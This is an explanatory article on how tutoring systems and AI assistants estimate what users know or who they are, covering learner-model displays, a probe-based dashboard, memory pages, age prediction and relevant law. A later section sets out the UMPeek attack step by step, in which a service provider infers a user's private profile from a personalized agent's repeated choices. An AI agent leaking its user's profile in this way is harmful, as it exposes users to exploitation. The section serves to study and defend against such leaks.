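For 35 of the students, the researchers picked one skill that the tutor rated above 0.6 and one that it rated below 0.4. The students rated themselves about equally good at both (4.97 out of 7 for the high skill and 5.16 for the low one). Long and Aleven think the tutor was probably right and the students were poor judges of themselves, but they also suggest that the students may not have understood the names of the skills. In the survey, only 8 of the 35 could give an example of a problem that used the high skill. Their teacher also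 found some of the names confusing.

An assistant that shows a user "statistical inference: 40%" would have the same problem. A statement of what happened is easier to check. For example, the assistant could show the person from an earlier section who misread a p-value, "On 3 March you read 0.03 as a 97% chance that the drug works."

Students also treated the bars as a goal, sometimes in place of learning. Their teacher wrote that they cared about turning the bars yellow and not much about what the bars meant. Falling bars annoyed them, and one student said, "If it goes down, you get mad."

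Comparisons with other people can discourage users too. Bull and Kay describe a simulator that shows medical students how they did against others. They warn that comparing a student with an expert may be unrealistic and discouraging, particularly as experts may work differently. Another of their examples, OLMlets, compares students with the level their teacher expects at that point in the course, so a low result early on needn't look like failure.

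### Letting people change the estimate

Letting people freely edit the model is the easiest way to handle disagreement, but Thomson and Mitrovic (2010) argue in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* that this makes the model less accurate, because students often over- or underestimate what they know.

Students seem to overestimate their mastery often. In one of the 26 studies reviewed in *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026), 75% of students in a programming course in Taiwan overestimated their mastery, and 66% changed their self-assessment after seeing feedback from the model. That is good if the model was right, but otherwise the students were learning to believe its mistakes.

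Many users don't want full control. Conati and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which an editable model was the least popular kind, because learners didn't trust their own judgement and expected more support from the system. They call this evidence anecdotal. In an earlier survey, about half of the students liked the idea of an editable model, so its appeal may fade with use.

Other systems let the student dispute the estimate with evidence. The first was Mr Collins, which taught the placement of pronouns in European Portuguese. The student and the system each rated their confidence in the student's knowledge on a four-point scale. If the two ratings were more than one point apart, a discussion began. Either side could ask for reasons, offer evidence or propose a compromise. For example, the student could say they had forgotten a rule, and the system could show the student's last five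 attempts.

Such systems need a rule for disagreements that discussion doesn't settle. Bull (2016), in *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today’s learner models*, describes several:

| System | What happens if the disagreement remains |
| --- | --- |
| Mr Collins | The model keeps both ratings |
| xOLM | The student's view wins |
| EER-Tutor | Test questions decide |
| EI-OSM | The teacher decides |

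The evidence for negotiation is limited because most trials of these systems had about ten people. The best comparison involved 25 children aged 10 and 11 who used a science tutor called CALMsystem. All of them got better at judging what they knew, and those who could also discuss the model with a chatbot improved more than those who could only look at it.

Bull reports that in a larger study, 110 children tended to raise their own levels and seldom lowered them. They may have believed they knew more or liked higher numbers. Students also have a practical reason to inflate the estimate in a tutor that ends practice when the estimate is high.

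EER-Tutor, Thomson and Mitrovic's database tutor, makes it harder for students to inflate its estimates of what they know. A student who thinks an estimate is too low clicks on the topic and gets a question about it. A right answer raises the estimate, and running out of attempts lowers it. Students also can't use these questions to skip material, because only solving real problems counts as covering it.

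A right answer on such a test is weaker evidence of knowledge when the user gets more than one try. Suppose the estimated probability that a user knows a topic is 0.30, and the question has four options. Someone who knows the topic gets it right on the first try 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't has a 25% chance of guessing it. A right answer on the first try raises the estimate to 0.61. With two tries, the guesser's chance is 50% and someone who knows the topic will almost certainly succeed, so a right answer raises the estimate only to 0.46.

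Tests like this suit a course, where other people rely on the result, but they would be excessive for most uses of an assistant. If a user says that they do understand regression and want the technical version, the assistant should accept that, because the user bears the consequences of being wrong.

### A dashboard for a chatbot's guesses

Open learner models display an estimate of the learner that designers built into the system. Language models have no such built-in estimate, but researchers can try to read one from their internal activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat interface with a panel that shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each estimate has a confidence percentage, and users can change the estimates.

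The display relied on probes, the simple classifiers introduced in the first section. The team had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users whose traits were known. They then added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the user's last message, as the beginning of a reply, and recorded the model's internal numbers at that point. For each category, such as "older adult", they trained a probe to tell it from the others:

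$$p = \sigma(x \cdot \theta)$$

Here x is a list of 5,120 internal numbers, θ is a list of weights the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a probability.

The controls used a second set of probes. The team trained these on the internal numbers at the end of the user's own message, without the added words. The weights of such a probe define a direction, for example towards "college education". When a user set a trait by hand, the software pushed the internal numbers in that direction while the model wrote its answer:

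$$x' = x + N\hat{v}$$

In this formula, v̂ is the direction of the push and N is its strength. The team set N to 8 in ten of the model's middle layers.

To test the controls for each trait, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with the trait pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to their settings, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

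| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the probes used for display | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of the probes used for control | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Answers matched to the right setting, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Answers matched to the right setting, display probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

The probes that read the traits best were slightly worse at changing the answers. For gender, they succeeded on 24 of 30 questions (80%), compared with 28 (93%) for the other probes. With 30 questions per trait, the gap for any one trait could be chance, but it was in the same direction for all four.

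Some of the changes affected the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it ruled out direct flights.

### How people reacted

Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 6.1 for wanting to see the user model and 6.0 for wanting the controls. Eight were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate. Five were uncomfortable seeing the estimates, and seven worried about privacy, for example that companies would use the information for advertising.

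The discomfort didn't necessarily make people want the estimates hidden. One participant preferred a user model she could see and correct to a hidden one. Another pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to set their own status to "low".

Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the plan shrank to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status lower. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad to have to misdescribe herself. These participants were in effect running small counterfactual tests. A single changed answer can be due to chance, but their findings would help a developer decide which gaps to test for properly.

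After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A display that always read "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right 86% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64. This comparison is a little unfair, since the dashboard had no data showing that its users were mostly students and researchers, but it shows that 78% accuracy is not evidence that the dashboard could infer much about them.

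The estimates were also more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%), averaged over all turns. This gap is uncertain because there were so few participants. If the gap is real, women would have to correct the display more often than men to get the same service.

### Whether the display shows what shapes the answer

A dashboard is useful only if its readings are related to the model's answers. The probes' high accuracy doesn't establish this, because the imaginary users' traits could be inferred about as well from their wording alone.

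The controls are better evidence, because adjusting the internal numbers changed the answers. But this shows only that an adjustment of that size can affect an answer. The same trait, at the level an ordinary conversation produces, may not have caused the answer the user got before using the controls.

Okamoto and Sarti's later study found that a model's estimate of the user's expertise was easiest to read at a layer where changing it had almost no effect on the answers. A developer who chose the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore show users a number that hardly influences the answers they get.

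A similar weakness is that the dashboard displays readings from one set of probes but steers the model with another, so a user who moves a setting from "female" to "male" is not changing exactly the quantity on display. The added words also prompt the model to guess a trait that it might never have inferred while giving advice on exercise.

Chen and colleagues several times saw a display correctly show what the model had inferred about a user when the inference itself was wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had classified him as a woman. To test whether a display is accurate about the model, a developer could collect conversations in which it is wrong about the user and check whether the answers fit the display or the actual person. The developer should also change the model's internal numbers only as far as ordinary conversations do,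 and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

A simpler way to show an estimate that affects the answer is for the assistant to state its assumption first, such as "I'll assume you've used regression before", and then answer on that basis. The assumption is likely to influence the answer because it is now part of the text from which the model produces it, and the user can correct the assumption in a few words. Traits that the model doesn't mention can still affect the answer, though. Asking the model afterwards why it answered as it did is less reliable, because language models often give convincing explanations that are false.

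### What current assistants show

The memory pages in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini resemble an editable learner model, but they cover only stored notes and summaries. They don't show what the assistant infers on the spot from wording, spelling or the kind of question someone asks.

| Display | What the user sees | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill bars | An estimate for each group of skills | The detailed rules behind each bar |
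| Chen and colleagues' dashboard | Guesses about four traits during the chat | Every other trait, and whether the guesses shaped the answer |
| Memory pages | Stored notes or a summary of them | Guesses the model makes from the current conversation |

So deleting a note may not have the effect the user expects. Someone can remove "is new to statistics" from memory and still get beginner's explanations, because their next question sounds like a beginner's. All three companies offer temporary or incognito chats that leave nothing in memory, but the assistant still makes inferences about the user during them.

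OpenAI does act openly on one inferred trait, the user's age. In January 2026, it began rolling out a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. The signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, how they use the service over time and the age they gave. If the system classifies someone as a minor, or can't tell, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. The account settings show whether these limits apply. An adult can remove them by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document, which an outside company, Persona, checks.

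This gives users a better way to correct an inference than they have for most others, because the result is visible, there is a place to object, and the standard of proof is clear. Its main drawback is that an adult has to submit a picture of their face or an official document to correct a guess based on much less sensitive data.

The number of adults who have to do this depends on how common minors are. As an invented example, if one user in ten is under 18, and the system catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, it will flag 90 minors and 45 adults out of 1,000 users. A third of the people it restricts would be adults. It would also miss ten minors, who have no reason to report the mistake. User corrections will therefore fix errors mostly in one direction, as they did with the children who raised their own levels.

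OpenAI could hardly let users simply edit their age, because the restriction exists partly to stop teenagers from claiming to be adults. There is no similar reason to stop users from editing an estimate of whether they understand fractions.

### What outsiders can work out

Even if only the user can open a profile, other people may be able to work out what is in it. Assistants increasingly act for their users, by booking restaurants or writing to suppliers, and their choices depend on the information they have about the user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) showed how much these choices can reveal.

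The attacker in their study is someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a service provider. The attacker can't see the stored records or ask what the assistant knows about the user, and may only make ordinary requests. The method, called UMPeek, has four steps:

1. *Find an open choice.* The attacker asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet. If the assistant recommends vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian.
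2. *Repeat the request.* If the assistant favours vegetarian food again, the first answer probably wasn't a fluke.
3. *Change the task.* The attacker asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Another vegetarian choice supports the guess, and a meat-heavy one contradicts it.
4. *Keep only what survives.* The attacker drops any guess that a later choice contradicts or that rests on a single ambiguous hint.

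Li and colleagues tried this on three memory systems with four sets of test tasks and up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of stored facts that the attacker finds. UMPeek scored 0.62. The best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10, largely because many of them are designed to extract stored text, which this attacker can't reach.

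Choosing the requests well mattered more than making many of them. In a smaller comparison, UMPeek scored 0.65, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.28. The first answer alone revealed almost nothing. More than a third of UMPeek's guesses didn't match the stored facts, so someone who used this method would also form false beliefs about people.

The team also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with a limit of three requests. UMPeek averaged 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the best earlier attack. The team used only 20 test cases per service, all with invented users and facts the service was known to have kept. The results show the leak exists in commercial systems, but they don't measure how much would leak about an average user.

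Two defences that checked each answer separately did little against repeated questions. After 16 follow-ups, the attack recovered about 65% as much against one of them, and 90% as much against the other, as it did with no defence. A third defence compared each choice with what the assistant would have done without the profile, and held back choices that differed too much. It lowered the average score to 0.19 but also made the assistant worse at its tasks. This loss is hard to avoid because the profile is often useful for the same differences that reveal it.

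An assistant's estimate of what its user knows could leak in the same way. Suppose an assistant thinks its user knows nothing about cars, so it asks a garage to explain what brake pads are. The garage can then infer that this customer probably won't notice an inflated bill. A developer can limit this by giving the assistant only the information it needs for the task. To book the repair, it needs the car's model and the days when the owner is free. It can explain the brake pads to the owner afterwards.

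### The law in late 2026

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferred data as well as data that people provide. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, interests or behaviour. A stored estimate of what a named person knows fits that definition.

People have the right to get a copy of their personal data, to have errors corrected, and in many cases to have the data deleted or to object to its use. Stricter rules apply when a company uses profiling to make a significant decision about someone with no human involved, such as refusing them a loan. The person can then ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually used, in terms the person can understand,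 and that a formula alone isn't enough. Choosing to explain statistics to someone more simply would rarely count as a significant decision, but rejecting their application for a course could.

An earlier ruling, *Nowak* (2017), deals with nearly the same problem as negotiated learner models. The court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correct data doesn't let candidates fix wrong answers afterwards. By the same reasoning, a student could challenge a record that attributes someone else's answers to them, but couldn't demand a higher estimate just because they want one.

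Inferences about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation get stronger protection, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers data that reveals such things only indirectly. It is less clear how the right of access applies to guesses that exist for a fraction of a second inside a language model, because the company stores no record of them to copy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data.

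The EU's AI Act classes an educational system as high-risk if its purpose is to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should get, or detect cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes using them to steer a student's learning, so a school tutor with knowledge tracing is likely to be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but not if they profile people. The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider offers the system, so a general assistant isn't high-risk merely because students use it.

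Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that moved the date for education to 2 December 2027.

The Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces has applied since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not from the content of text. A school in the EU therefore can't use a webcam to detect bored students, but software could still look for signs of boredom in what they write, subject to the GDPR. Keystroke data like Park and colleagues' would be easier to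 use lawfully for estimating expertise than for estimating frustration.

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 is the main law on student records. It applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funding. Parents, or students once they turn 18 or enter college, can see education records within 45 days of asking and request changes to any that are inaccurate or misleading. If the school still refuses after a hearing, they can add a statement to the record. As in *Nowak*, they can't use this procedure to dispute whether a grade was deserved.

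FERPA lets a school share records with a software company without consent if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the company uses the records. A tutoring system's estimates of a student can be education records if the company keeps them for the school. FERPA doesn't cover someone who uses an assistant on their own account.

Other American rules fill part of that gap. In California, the inferences a company uses to build a profile of someone count as personal information, and people can ask to see them. A revised federal rule forbids companies to keep the personal data of children under 13 indefinitely and requires a written policy on how long they keep it. Companies had to comply by 22 April 2026.

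### A checklist

Before an assistant stores or acts on an estimate of a user, its developer should be able to answer these points in writing:

- *Purpose.* Which decision does the estimate change? An estimate of the job applicant's spreadsheet skills can determine the next exercise. If a counterfactual test shows that an estimate changes nothing useful, the developer should stop collecting it.
- *Retention.* When does the estimate expire? It should lapse when the goal does, for example after the interview. Deleting it should also remove the summaries that the system built from it.
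- *Display.* Can the user see the estimate, the evidence and the date, in words they understand? If the assistant makes an assumption on the spot that affects the answer, it should state the assumption in the answer.
- *Correction.* Who decides when the user disagrees? If only the user bears the consequences, the user should. If others rely on the estimate, as with a course grade or an age limit, the user should have a way to prove their case that reveals as little as possible.
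- *Off switch.* Does switching personalisation off stop the system from using old records as well as adding new ones? The developer should check that answers without a profile are just as accurate, so that nobody has to give up good answers for privacy. The settings page should also explain that the assistant can still draw conclusions from the current conversation.
- *Uses ruled out.* What will the company never do with the estimate? The list should include setting prices, targeting advertisements, informing an employer and leaving out facts that the person needs. It should also forbid the assistant to pass the estimate to the businesses it deals with on the user's behalf, and the developer should test this with repeated ordinary requests, as Li and colleagues did.
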